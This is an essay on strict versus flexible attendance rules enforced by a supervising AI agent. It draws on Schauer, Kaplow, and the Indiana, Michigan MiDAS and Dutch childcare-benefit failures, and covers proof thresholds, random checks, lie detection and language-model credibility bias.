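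The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes two ways a rule can miss its purpose. It is *over-inclusive* if it covers cases it has no reason to cover, and *under-inclusive* if it leaves out cases it should cover. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear. A rule that gives penalty points for every unplanned absence applies to a worker who is in the hospital but not to one who clocks in on time and sleeps in the stockroom. A supervising agent should be much slower to correct under-inclusion than over-inclusion, because stretching the attendance rule to cover the nap would punish someone under a rule they had not broken.

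For Schauer, following a rule means giving it weight even when it leads to the wrong result. Someone who drops a rule whenever it conflicts with its purpose is using it only as a rule of thumb. There are several good arguments for following a rule even when the result is wrong, though doing so may seem perverse.

### The case for strictness

Schauer's main argument for strict rules is that they can lead to fewer mistakes. An official who may set a rule aside whenever it seems unjust will correct some bad results, but will also misjudge some cases that the rule would have got right. Schauer thinks it would not be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten, even though anyone could look at one of the six and see that it was wrong.

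Suppose that 1,000 workers each miss a shift, and 40 of them have a valid excuse. A strict policy wrongly refuses all 40. A supervising agent that listens to excuses might recognize all 40, but if another 260 workers offer false or weak excuses and it accepts one in five of those, it wrongly grants 52. The strict policy then makes fewer mistakes. Schauer also counts how much harm each mistake does, which can reverse the result. If a wrongful refusal does twice as much harm as a wrongful grant, the strict policy's 40 mistakes do as much harm as 80 wrongful grants, compared with the agent's 52. An employer needs figures like these before it can claim that strictness prevents mistakes, and few employers have them.

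Predictability is a more familiar argument, but Schauer calls it "often overstated". A clear rule lets people work out what they must do without asking an official. For example, a worker who knows that the fourth late arrival brings a warning can set an extra alarm. An exception for hospital stays would not make that schedule any harder to understand. Vague exceptions reduce predictability much more than narrow ones do.

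Strictness also protects people who don't like to ask for favours. Will Larson's *Work the policy, not the exceptions*, an essay for managers, describes a former colleague whose motto was "If you don't ask for it, you'll never get it" and who kept asking management for special treatment. Larson believes that fairness requires consistency. He argues that granting exceptions often leads to bias, and that leaders end up spending more and more time ruling on requests to escape policies they wrote themselves, a burden he calls *exception debt*.

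His point about fairness applies well to attendance. Workers who speak confidently and get on well with their manager probably gain the most from the manager's discretion. Richmond's dining staff complained about inconsistent managers, among other things. A strict policy also gives workers no reason to invent an illness.

The last argument is about cost. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes *rules*, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from *standards*, such as "drive with reasonable care", whose content a court works out afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so they are cheaper overall when the same situation comes up often.

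Suppose an employer needs 200 hours to write a detailed attendance rule and 20 hours to write "absences must be reasonable". Applying the rule takes one minute per case, and judging reasonableness takes 20. The detailed rule takes less time overall after about 570 cases, which a large warehouse could reach within weeks. If a language model cuts the time for judging reasonableness to two minutes, that threshold rises to 10,800 cases. Saving time is thus a weaker argument for strictness than it was when Kaplow wrote, although the vaguer standard still leaves workers unsure in advance what counts as reasonable.

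Kaplow also separates the question of whether to settle the law in advance from the question of how detailed it should be. A rule can have thirty exceptions and still be settled in advance. An employer can therefore excuse hospital stays and closed roads without giving anyone discretion, which is compatible with most of the arguments for strictness.

Schauer also makes an argument about power. He imagines a police officer who wants to bug a suspect without a court order, in a case outside the emergencies that the law lists. Even if bugging the suspect would be best, Schauer would not let the officer decide that, because the officer would then be revising the rule rather than applying it. Employers may feel the same about a supervising agent, and let it apply a list of exceptions but not add to the list.

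### Indiana: missed paperwork as "failure to cooperate"

In December 2006, Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process applications for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and TANF (cash aid for poor families). *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how the application process changed. Before the contract, a local caseworker looked after a set of families and guided them through the process. Afterward, people applied online or by phone, and each call reached a different operator, who took tasks from a computerized queue.

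State officials had worried that personal relationships between caseworkers and families invited fraud. They had some grounds for this, including a case in which a caseworker and members of a church congregation took $62,000. But the new system also removed the person most likely to know why a family had missed a deadline.

The ACLU, a civil-liberties group whose Indiana branch fought the policy in court, says applicants had to supply as many as 20 to 30 documents and the state rejected them if one was missing. Sometimes the system had lost the missing document. Wu and Meyer report that about 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed in December 2007 and that nearly 283,000 had been lost by early 2009. In *Caseworkers vs Computers*, Eubanks (2013) writes that phone interviews came hours or even days late, and that operators recorded people who missed the call as uncooperative. One nun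 lost her benefits because she was playing the church organ on the day of an interview she had repeatedly tried to reschedule.

Omega Young, who had ovarian cancer, could not make an appointment to renew her Medicaid in the fall of 2008. She called to explain that she was in hospital. According to NPR's *Automating Inequality* (2018), the state cut off her benefits anyway, for "failure to cooperate". Unlike the warehouse worker with appendicitis, she was able to give notice, but her explanation did not reach anyone who would act on it. Wu and Meyer also found that operators sometimes recommended denials just to make their work look timely.

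The state halted the rollout in January 2009, after it had reached 59 of 92 counties. Wu and Meyer used this as a natural experiment, comparing enrolment in those counties with enrolment in most of the others, based on records of nearly three million recipients. One year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% for food stamps, 24% for TANF and 4% for Medicaid. Wu and Meyer attribute much of the difference between programs to how often people had to renew. TANF families in Indiana had to renew every six months and Medicaid recipients typically once a year, so TANF families had more chances to miss a deadline.

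Supporters of strict paperwork often argue that it deters people who don't need help. Wu and Meyer found some support for this among new applicants, since those the system screened out tended to be less needy. But among people already receiving benefits, the system removed those with lower incomes, less education and more disability. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the automated counties four years after the system ended.

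This comparison is better evidence than the million denials in three years that Eubanks later cited to NPR. A recession had greatly increased applications, and some of the people the state turned down would not have qualified under any system.

Indiana decided to end the contract in December 2009 and restored more face-to-face help. In the lawsuit that followed, a trial court awarded the state $128 million and credited IBM with about $49.5 million (Indiana Supreme Court, 2019).

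The Indiana Supreme Court had already ruled on the denials in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012). Sheila Perdue, who has severe hearing loss, struggled to hear her telephone interviewer and asked to meet in person, but the interviewer refused. She went to a help centre, got no help, and filled in the forms as well as she could. The state then ended her benefits. The court ruled that the state should have made reasonable accommodations for her disability. It also held the denial notices unconstitutional because they gave codes such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income" without the facts behind them, so people could not tell what they had supposedly done wrong or prepare an appeal.

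The court still allowed strict deadlines. The applicants had argued that the state could deny food stamps only to people who *refused* to cooperate, but the court held that *failing* to cooperate was enough. Under the federal regulations, however, a delay is the household's fault only if the agency has done everything it is required to do to help. The automated process often ignored this exception.

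### Michigan: discrepancies as fraud

Michigan launched MiDAS, a $47 million system for unemployment benefits, in late 2013. A state report described it as designed to operate "without human intervention", according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). The program compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and treated many of the differences as fraud.

Claimants who sued in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) described how the program could accuse an honest person of fraud. It spread income that an employer had reported for a three-month quarter evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in January, lost the job and then correctly reported no income, the program counted $500 of unreported income for every week of unemployment in that quarter. It then sent a questionnaire about whether the person had intentionally given false information. Many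 of these questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked, and anyone who did not answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud by default.

Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but MiDAS presumed that intention. A discrepancy may come from a claimant's honest mistake, an employer's error or, as in this example, the program's own arithmetic. A claimant's failure to answer adds very little evidence if they never saw the question.

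Michigan Public (2016) reported that people had 30 days to contest a finding and could lose up to four times the disputed amount through deductions from their wages or tax refunds. David Vela, an electrician, never had the chance to appeal because the agency sent the notice to the wrong address. He learned of the accusation two years later, when he began losing a quarter of his weekly pay, according to Michigan Public (2015).

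The published error rates differ because they cover different cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of the automated findings and found 93% of those wrong. The agency acknowledged to Government Technology that the system ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and falsely accused about 20,000 people in that time. Staff had played some part in about 28,000 other findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between their error rates does not measure how much the staff helped. But an error rate of nearly half is terrible for fraud accusations, whether people or software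 make them.

The agency's final count was 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people, and it agreed to refund $20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Legislators passed a bill to stop the agency from finding fraud based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

### The Netherlands: full repayment for small errors

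Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and settle the account after the year ends. The benefit covers part of the cost, and the parents pay the rest. For years the tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share were entitled to nothing.

Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000 and the parents owed €2,000, but they could prove they had paid only €1,800. If the tax authority had reduced the benefit in proportion to the unproven costs, they would have had to repay about €167. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they had to repay the full €10,000. Many families got into serious debt this way. The tax authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and refused them the normal payment plans.

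Unlike Omega Young, many of these parents got a hearing. They wrote letters, filed objections and went to court. But the benefits law had no general hardship clause, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. It then ruled that the law allowed proportionate repayment.

A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), criticized the government, the tax authority, parliament and the courts. Parliament added a hardship clause in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. It promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and tens of thousands of parents turned out to have been wronged.

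Software played a smaller part in the affair than some accounts suggest. From 2013 the tax authority used a statistical model to select applications for officials to check, and one of its risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data-protection authority found this discriminatory. The model affected which families came under suspicion, but the ruinous repayments came from how officials and judges read the law, so different families would have faced the same repayments if the model had been fair.

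### Faults of software and faults of policy

The three systems failed at different points:

| System | Could people give a reason? | Could someone act on it? | How did the system treat intent? | Did the rule have an exception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Yes, if they got through by phone | Often not in practice | It counted missed steps as non-cooperation | Yes, but staff often did not apply it |
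| Michigan | Only through a form that many never saw | Not while the system ran alone | It inferred fraud from mismatches and silence | Yes, since honest mistakes are not fraud |
| Netherlands | Yes, in letters and appeals | Officials and judges thought the law forbade it | Officials often presumed intent or gross negligence | Not as courts read it before 2019 |

Asking what a careful person would have done with the same instructions helps separate software faults from policy faults. In Michigan, a careful clerk would probably have noticed that someone who lost a job in January had no wages in March. The income-spreading was a software fault, but the legislature had set the fourfold penalty and the 30-day deadline. In the Netherlands, a careful clerk would have demanded the €10,000, as many clerks did.

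Indiana is harder to classify because the old caseworkers had applied much the same eligibility law with better results, since they knew the families and could track down a missing form. Sahota (2026), in *AI Is a Stickler for the Rules, but Rules Don't See Everything*, argues that companies tend to automate the written process and lose the small adjustments experienced staff make to it. He imagines fraud investigators who keep overriding one kind of alert because they have learned it is usually harmless. His article offers no data, but Indiana fits the description well. Unwritten adjustments can also hide favouritism, so an employer about to automate attendance should first check which absences its managers have been excusing, and for whom.

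Indiana used forms and call centres, MiDAS compared records, and the Dutch model produced risk scores. None of these systems was a language model, which could have linked "I'm in hospital" to a missed interview or identified Perdue's request as one for an accommodation. It might also have detected the January wages. Of these systems' failures, missing a plainly stated reason is therefore the one employers can most hope to avoid with newer technology.

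The other failures could happen again with any model. If a supervising agent understands that a worker is in hospital but can only choose between "present" and "no-show", the worker still gets the points. An agent that phones an old number will get no reply, and an employer can instruct it to treat silence as an admission. If managers judge the agent by how many cases it closes in an hour, it may issue premature denials, as happened in Indiana. Language models also add a new uncertainty, because a model that understands an excuse may not depart from the wording of its instructions to accept it. Experiments have begun to measure whether models will do so.

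### Between rigid rules and open discretion

Written exception clauses are the simplest compromise. A list of exceptions, such as hospital stays, bereavement and jury service, is predictable and easy to apply. But it also implies that other reasons do not count, so a worker stranded by a flood may be worse off than under a policy with no list. The employer can add a general clause for events beyond the worker's control that made it unsafe or impossible to attend. Someone then has to judge whether attending was unsafe or impossible, but only in the few cases the list does not cover.

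Schauer offers a way to keep such a clause from making the rule ineffective. He thinks American law treats many rules as *presumptive*, meaning that a judge follows the rule unless there is a reason "of great strength" against it. A slightly better result in one case is not enough. Critics object that a judge must examine everything to know whether such a reason exists, so the rule saves no work. Schauer tentatively answers that the judge takes a quick look and investigates only if something stands out.

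A supervising agent can take this quick look at every case with very little effort. Before adding points, it could check for a message from the worker, an open leave request, a road closure or several absences at the same site. If it finds any of these, it should hold the points and investigate. If it finds none, it can apply the rule provisionally, but it should not conclude that the worker had no excuse, because the hospital patient's record would also have looked empty until the sister's text arrived.

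Precedents address the complaint about unequal treatment. When a manager excuses the first worker who met a closed road, the agent can record the relevant facts, such as the official closure and the lack of another route. The next worker in the same situation should get the same answer without having to plead for it. Each decision also makes later ones easier, so a vague standard gradually becomes something like a rule.

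Hart warned that there is no single method for deciding which rule a precedent sets. Later judges can narrow the rule by finding a relevant difference, or widen it by dropping a condition. If the next driver turns back at deep water on a road that is still officially open, the agent has to decide whether the first worker's excuse depended on the official closure or on the danger. The danger is the better reading, since the closure was only evidence of it. The agent should therefore record the underlying reason for each excuse. The employer also needs a way to overrule a bad precedent before the agent applies it to hundreds of people.

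**Revising the rule** is Larson's own solution. He advises managers to collect requests for exceptions as test cases instead of granting them, then revise the policy after, say, a month, so that everyone benefits. He also warns against revising too often, because a policy that changes constantly is no different from a series of exceptions.

This works well for his main example, a policy on which teams employees may join. It is too harsh for penalties, because a worker can lose a job while the requests accumulate. An employer could fix this by suspending the points in disputed cases until it revises the rule, then applying the new rule to those cases. If nine workers ask in one month to be excused for arriving at 6:04 because the first bus gets in then, the employer would do better to start the shift at 6:15 than to keep excusing them every month. The later start would also help the passengers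 who never asked.

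## Deciding whether a claimed excuse is true

An agent that looks for a reason before it adds points will hear many more excuses than one running a no-fault program, and some of them will be false. A worker who overslept can claim a stomach bug, and if they were alone, no witness can confirm or contradict it.

The agent can save effort by deciding whether a reason would be good enough before it investigates whether the reason is true. If a worker admits to skipping a shift for a football match, which the policy doesn't excuse, the agent has no reason to ask for the ticket. If a worker reports a migraine and the policy excuses migraines, the agent only has to decide whether the report is true, and the law limits how much it may ask about someone's health. Separating the two questions also makes the decision easier to challenge, because the worker can tell whether to dispute the policy or provide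 evidence.

### How sure the agent needs to be

The agent will rarely be certain, so it has to act on a probability. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *G* the cost of a wrongful grant and *R* the cost of a wrongful refusal. Granting the claim is a mistake only if it is false, so the expected cost of granting is (1 − *p*) × *G*. Refusing is a mistake only if the claim is true, so the expected cost of refusing is *p* × *R*. Granting is the cheaper choice when

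*p* > *G* / (*G* + *R*)

John Kaplan, an American law professor, proposed in 1968 that judges and jurors reason this way. The formula applies only once someone has looked for the truth, is still unsure, and has to act anyway. This answers a natural objection in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13*, a set of notes on Kaplan's article, that the job of judges and jurors is to find the truth, not to maximize anything.

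If wrongly accepting an excuse and wrongly refusing one are equally bad, the threshold for accepting an excuse is a 0.5 probability that it is true. This matches the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts. If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. The agent then penalizes people only when it is at least 90% sure that their excuse is false, a standard that few people would call too lenient in a criminal court.

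The ratio should depend on the case. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow rejects using one ratio of errors for every medical treatment. A doctor should weigh how likely the disease is and how the treatment would affect patients with and without it. Similarly, under SHRM's sample policy, five points are a nuisance to a worker with a clean record but mean dismissal for one who already has 15. *R* is much larger for the second worker, so the agent should demand less proof. If a ride-hailing company thinks reinstating a drunk driver is five times as bad as suspending a sober one, its threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83.

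### How false claims hurt honest workers

Suppose that 90% of sickness claims are genuine, and that a doctor's note accompanies 80% of the genuine claims and 20% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 900 are genuine, and 180 of those lack a note. The other 100 are false, and 80 of those lack a note. So 180 of the 260 claims without a note, or 69%, are genuine. If the agent's threshold for granting a claim is a 10% chance that it is genuine, it should grant a claim without a note.

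Now suppose workers learn that the agent approves everything, and false claims increase until only 30% of claims are genuine. Out of 1,000 claims, 60 genuine ones and 560 false ones now come without a note. A claim without a note therefore has just under a 10% chance of being genuine (60 out of 620), and the agent should refuse it. A sick worker without a note is then refused because other people made false claims, even though the worker has done nothing differently.

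This second case is extreme because, if people fall ill as often as before, false claims must rise from 100 to 2,100 to bring the genuine share down to 30%. With these figures, the decision changes when the genuine share falls below about 31%, so an employer would need good evidence of very widespread cheating before it refused everyone who lacked a note.

### Random checks

An employer can discourage false claims by checking a random share of all claims. Suppose that a false claim gains the worker *b* if nobody checks it and costs the worker *F* if someone does. If the employer checks a share *q* of claims, the liar gains *b* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *F* with probability *q*. On average, lying does not pay when

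*q* ≥ *b* / (*b* + *F*)

Checking one claim in ten is enough if the penalty is nine times the gain, but the employer has to check one in five if the penalty is only four times the gain. The formula holds only if every check uncovers the truth. If a check catches only half of the false claims, the employer must check twice as many. A heavier penalty lets the employer check fewer people, but checks sometimes go wrong for honest workers, and a very heavy penalty makes each of those mistakes ruinous.

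If the agent chooses at random which claims to check, it doesn't accuse anyone by checking. If the checks are reliable, their results also show what share of claims is genuine, which the agent needs for its calculation and would otherwise have to guess.

*Friday Morning Fever* (Boeri, di Porto and colleagues, 2021) analyses a national experiment with checks on employees' sick leave. Between November 2017 and January 2018, Italy's social security agency sent doctors on about 4,200 unannounced home visits to randomly chosen public employees on sick leave. Over the next 16 months, employees who had received a visit took about 12% fewer sick days than the others, a drop of 5.5 days from an average of 47. No fixed penalty applied, and employees whom the doctors found fit for work or away from home lost only about 2% of their pay over the following year. The agency saved roughly nine euros in sick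 pay for every euro it spent on visits.

Sick days also fell, by 4.3, among employees whom the doctors had found properly on leave. The visit may have deterred some of them from cheating later, while others may have gone to work ill to avoid another visit. A count of sick days can't distinguish between the two, so part of the saving may have come from people working while sick. Another limitation is that the experiment measured how a visit affects the person who receives it, whereas the formula is about people who know that a visit is possible.

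### What honest people pay

If most claims are genuine, random checks mostly burden people who are telling the truth. Italian public employees on sick leave had to be at home from nine to noon and from three to six in case a doctor came. Doctor's notes take up both patients' and doctors' time. MPR News' *Docs push back against employers' 'doctor's note' requirement* (2015) mentions a physician in Nova Scotia who invoices employers. The Canadian province of Manitoba has limited employers' right to demand notes for short illnesses since October 1, 2026, partly to relieve its health system, according to the Government of Manitoba's *Sick Notes for Employee Absences* (2026).

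Some honest workers can't get a note. People's Law School's *Can my employer insist I provide proof of being ill*, a Canadian guide, points out that someone who has already recovered may be unable to obtain one, and suggests that a pharmacy receipt might be enough for an absence of a few days. Workers who have no regular doctor or can't afford a visit may also be unable to get a note. If only 30% of claims in some group are genuine, and only 40% of the genuinely ill workers can get a note, a claim without one is still 24% likely to be true, and the agent should grant it.

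An employer can reduce these costs by paying for any check it orders or by asking fewer questions. LSU Law's *Release from Work Certifications* describes plans that give employees a number of personal days to use for any purpose, so employees have no incentive to fake an illness and the employer has no need to inquire. But the number of days is limited, and a disabled worker may be entitled to more time off.

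### Fair inquiry and the burden of proof

A calculated probability is of little use if nobody has gathered the evidence for it. British employment law has a standard test for this, from *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), in which a shop accused an employee of abusing her staff discount and she denied it. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Reilly v Sandwell Metropolitan Borough Council* (2018) that the employer must have believed the employee was guilty of misconduct, had reasonable grounds for the belief, and investigated reasonably before forming it.

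The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Lamb v Teva UK Ltd* (2026) shows what a reasonable investigation can look like. A warehouse worker got an electric shock from a forklift charger with a split cable. Craig Lamb, an engineering supervisor, said he had not known about the fault, which might have been a good excuse. But a colleague said he had reported it to Lamb, and video showed Lamb inspecting the cable weeks earlier. The investigator told Lamb about both. When Lamb then blamed a junior technician, the company interviewed the two men again. Among other flaws in the process, the investigator was also a witness, but the appeal tribunal let Lamb's dismissal stand.

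A supervising agent can follow the same steps by comparing the claim with independent records, showing the worker anything that contradicts it, and following up the answer. Michigan's MiDAS program stopped once it found a contradiction. *Burchell*'s requirement of genuine belief is harder for software to meet, because a score of 0.93 is hardly a belief. Having a manager confirm the software's recommendations may not meet it either, since a manager who confirms forty in a minute may have no belief about any of them.

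An employer can pass the *Burchell* test and still be wrong about what happened. Solicitors Journal's *Fieldfisher v Rustambekov* reports on a case in which the appeal tribunal overturned a ruling for a dismissed employee because the lower tribunal had decided for itself what happened, instead of asking whether the employer had reasonable grounds for its belief. An employer that wants to avoid wrongly refusing excuses should therefore treat the test as a minimum.

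The *burden of proof* determines which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. In a British unfair-dismissal case, the employer must prove its reason for the dismissal, but neither side bears the burden on whether the dismissal was fair. A points program puts the whole burden on the worker, because the points stay unless someone removes them. A threshold of 0.10 for accepting an excuse puts most of the burden on the employer.

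Whoever can get the evidence most easily should supply it. The worker should say what happened and when, but the agent can look up a road closure or a cancelled train itself and shouldn't ask a stranded worker for a screenshot.

*Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, an economic comparison of legal systems, argues that the standard of proof that minimizes errors may not give people the best incentives. An employer that uses random checks to deter false claims has less need to deter them by demanding more proof from everyone.

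### Documents that anyone can forge

Employers have relied on documents partly because documents used to be hard to fake. Personnel Today's *Employers warned to be vigilant about fake sick notes* describes patients altering genuine notes to extend their leave, people inventing letters, and websites selling replica notes from Britain's National Health Service. It attributes the forgeries to editing software. Generative AI now lets anyone produce a plausible clinic letter, pharmacy receipt or photograph of a flooded road within minutes. Even genuine documents can be weak evidence. The Australian law firm HopgoodGanim writes in *Sick leave in the digital age* that employers question the value of online medical certificates because they are so easy to obtain.

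In the earlier example, 20% of the people who made false claims had a note. The table shows how the probability that a claim is true changes if that share is 70%.

| Share of claims that are genuine | Forging is hard: note | Forging is hard: no note | Forging is easy: note | Forging is easy: no note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 69% | 91% | 86% |
| 30% | 63% | 9.7% | 33% | 22% |

When forging is easy, a note is weaker evidence that a claim is genuine. The lack of a note is also weaker evidence against the claim, because a liar would probably have brought one. When only 30% of claims are genuine, easy forging raises the probability that a claim without a note is genuine from just under 10% to 22%, and the agent should now grant it. An employer that responds to forgery by insisting more firmly on notes mostly rewards people who are willing to forge them.

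Asking the supposed author of a note works better. The Medical Defence Union, which advises British doctors, says that a doctor can sometimes comment on whether a document is authentic without breaching confidentiality. The agent should pass a suspicious note to someone legally allowed to contact the clinic. That person should look up the clinic's number instead of using the one on the note, because a forger can put any number there.

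### Lie detection from text

An agent cannot reliably tell from the wording of a message whether it is true. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) combined the results of 3,653 classifiers in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half of the statements were lies. Large language models did slightly worse than simpler statistical methods, and accuracy was lower on new data. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, the classifiers' average accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% accuracy of always guessing the more common kind.

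If a detector correctly classifies 74.4% of genuine claims and 74.4% of false ones, it will flag about 230 of the 900 genuine claims and 74 of the 100 false ones in the set of 1,000. About three out of four people it flags are therefore telling the truth. Even if only 30% of claims were genuine, a flagged claim would still have a 13% chance of being true. If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful grant, refusal is justified only when that chance is below 10%, so the detector's result alone doesn't justify refusal in either case.

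Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, asked four language models to judge 700 statements, including court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. The models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people are. Adding instructions based on seven theories of deception made little difference to accuracy, but the share of statements judged true ranged from 32% to 88% depending on the theory. An employer that tells its agent to watch for signs of lying may therefore get more accusations that are no more accurate. The newest models might do better, but a message as short as "sorry, been sick all night" contains very little to analyse, even for an excellent model.

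Asking for details that someone could check is more promising. If a worker claims to have been ill, the agent can ask when the illness began and whether the worker bought medicine or spoke to anyone. Many honest people are alone when they are ill and buy nothing, so a lack of such details is only weak evidence that the excuse is false.

### Whose word the agent believes

When there is so little evidence, the agent's decision depends largely on how far it trusts the speaker. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases in which prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a listener to give them less credibility than they deserve. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) quotes her description of it as "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". Human managers have prejudices of this kind. Royle (2026),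 in *Bosses are convinced Gen Z fake Wi-Fi outages and sick days*, reports that managers suspect their youngest staff of faking these excuses, although half of senior managers do so themselves.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 language models texts with the same content in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Fourteen models rated the dialect versions less credible. Across all 19, the average share of texts judged credible was 14 percentage points lower for the dialect. In a separate test with names, 18 models rated people with typically Black names as less self-disciplined, a bias that could lead an agent to wrongly assume that a late worker overslept. Switching to another supplier's model probably wouldn't help, because *From a River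 in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found negative associations with speakers of the same dialect in at least nine of ten models from several parts of the world.

Törnberg's models showed the opposite bias on one question, rating people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names. He suspects developers have corrected the bias that auditors look for most. An employer that tests its agent only by swapping names could therefore miss a bias against dialect.

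Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, found a bias that is even easier to miss. Models used another participant's report to work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from, and stated how reliable that participant was. One OpenAI model, set to reason at length, treated the report as worthless in 46% of sessions when the prompt described the participant as Black and in 9% when it described them as white. In the remaining sessions it trusted Black participants slightly more, so an audit of those sessions alone would miss this bias. But Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, and a larger OpenAI model discarded white participants' reports somewhat more often. If a supervising agent discards a worker's explanation, the no-show stays on the record, just as it would if the agent disbelieved the explanation.

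Simple instructions to the model backfired. When Arnold and colleagues warned the smaller OpenAI model, run at a lower reasoning setting, that reports were not always accurate, the share of Black participants' reports it discarded rose from 34% to 72%, and the racial gap widened. When they told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it discarded most reports from everyone. The model did better when they scored its trust over twelve rounds and showed it after each one whether the report had been true. In four of the five setups, the racial gap almost disappeared by the last rounds. Random checks could give a supervising agent similar feedback. But hardly any worker will have twelve sick days checked, so the agent would have to learn mostly from checks on other people's claims, which Arnold and colleagues did not test.

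### The worker who overslept

The warehouse worker wakes at nine and writes, "Sorry, been up all night with a stomach bug." Most policies that allow any excuses would excuse an absence for a stomach bug, so the agent only has to decide whether the claim is true. If 90% of such claims are genuine, the lack of a note lowers the chance that this one is true to 69%, and the agent should excuse the absence. The agent will have believed a lie, but excusing such absences is still the right policy, because refusing everyone who makes this claim without a note would penalize more than twice as many sick workers as liars. The agent can also ask why the worker didn't call. Someone who was up all night could have phoned before six, so the claimed illness doesn't excuse the failure to call.

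Random checks will achieve little here, because a one-day stomach bug leaves no trace by the time anyone looks. If a check exposes only one false claim in ten, the employer would have to check every claim to deter lying, even with a penalty nine times what the liar gains.

Reducing the penalty for admitting a violation lets an employer deter lying while detecting fewer false excuses. Suppose a worker loses 3 points for admitting to oversleeping, 15 for a lie that is detected and none for a lie that succeeds. On average, lying has no advantage once the employer detects one false claim in five. If the worker loses only 1 point for the honest answer, detecting one in fifteen is enough. A worker who admits to oversleeping and offers to be there by ten also still does most of a day's work.

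Now suppose a colleague shows the manager a message in which the worker wrote, "Slept through my alarm, telling them I'm ill." The excuse is probably false, but a mistake would now do more harm, because the employer may dismiss the worker for dishonesty. According to Thompsons' *Pulling a sickie*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Metroline West v Ajaj* (2015), a case about a bus driver's injury, that an employee who "pulls a sickie" is dishonest and commits a fundamental breach of trust. If wrongly dismissing someone is 99 times as bad as letting a lie pass, the employer should be 99% sure of the lie before dismissing the worker. Screenshots are easy to fake, and a person who was ill all night may well sleep through an alarm. Someone should show the worker the message and hear their answer before the employer decides.

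Failing to prove an excuse is also different from lying. In *Chand v EE Ltd* (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2026), an employer had dismissed a woman over four incidents it considered fraudulent. The first tribunal found no reasonable basis for calling any of them fraud, but upheld the dismissal because one was a serious departure from company policy. She won her appeal. A supervising agent should therefore record "accepted", "unproven" and "false" as separate findings, and use "false" only after a proper inquiry. It should not record "false" when the only evidence against a worker is a missing note.

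## Who has the authority to grant an exception

A supervising agent can be convinced that an excuse is true and good enough but have no power to accept it. In the Dutch childcare-benefit affair, officials heard many parents' reasons but believed the law didn't allow them to act on those reasons. A manager can also have the power to accept an excuse, through a button marked "excuse", without having been told why the worker was away.

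An employer can't give an agent powers that the employer lacks, and no employer has the power to penalize conduct that a statute exempts. The agent should therefore first check whether the law protects the conduct. If it doesn't, the agent should check whether the employer's policy allows exceptions, forbids them or doesn't mention them.

### When the law has already decided

If the law exempts the conduct, the agent should withhold the penalty whatever its instructions are. The agent may misread the law, for example by assuming that every hospital patient has worked enough hours to qualify for federal leave. It can therefore hold the points, name the law that may apply and have someone who handles leave make the final ruling.

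If that person replies that the worker lacks the hours and no other law applies, the agent can apply the policy. If a manager replies, "I know it's protected, add the points anyway," the agent should refuse and say so. The manager may then enter the points by hand, so the refusal won't always protect the worker, but it does leave a record that the agent warned the manager.

Cases are harder when the law is disputed, as when lawyers disagree about whether a second walkout belongs to a planned series of strikes. An agent that refused every order it thought mistaken would be deciding legal questions it has no authority to settle. In such cases it should accept a reasoned decision from the person responsible for legal compliance and record the reasons.

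### When the policy gives discretion or is silent

An agent with discretion should use it. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and was refused a government grant because the ministry did not pay for items under £25. The House of Lords allowed the ministry to have such a rule, as long as officials were willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The case binds public bodies, not employers, but an agent that rejected every reason not on a list would not be using discretion in this sense.

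The main argument against giving an agent discretion is that it can make the same mistake at every site on the same morning, while a supervisor with poor judgment affects perhaps thirty people. An employer can reduce this risk by letting the agent grant excuses on its own but requiring a person to approve any refusal that would lead to a warning or dismissal. Someone should also check a random sample of the granted excuses, since appeals won't reveal those that were wrongly granted.

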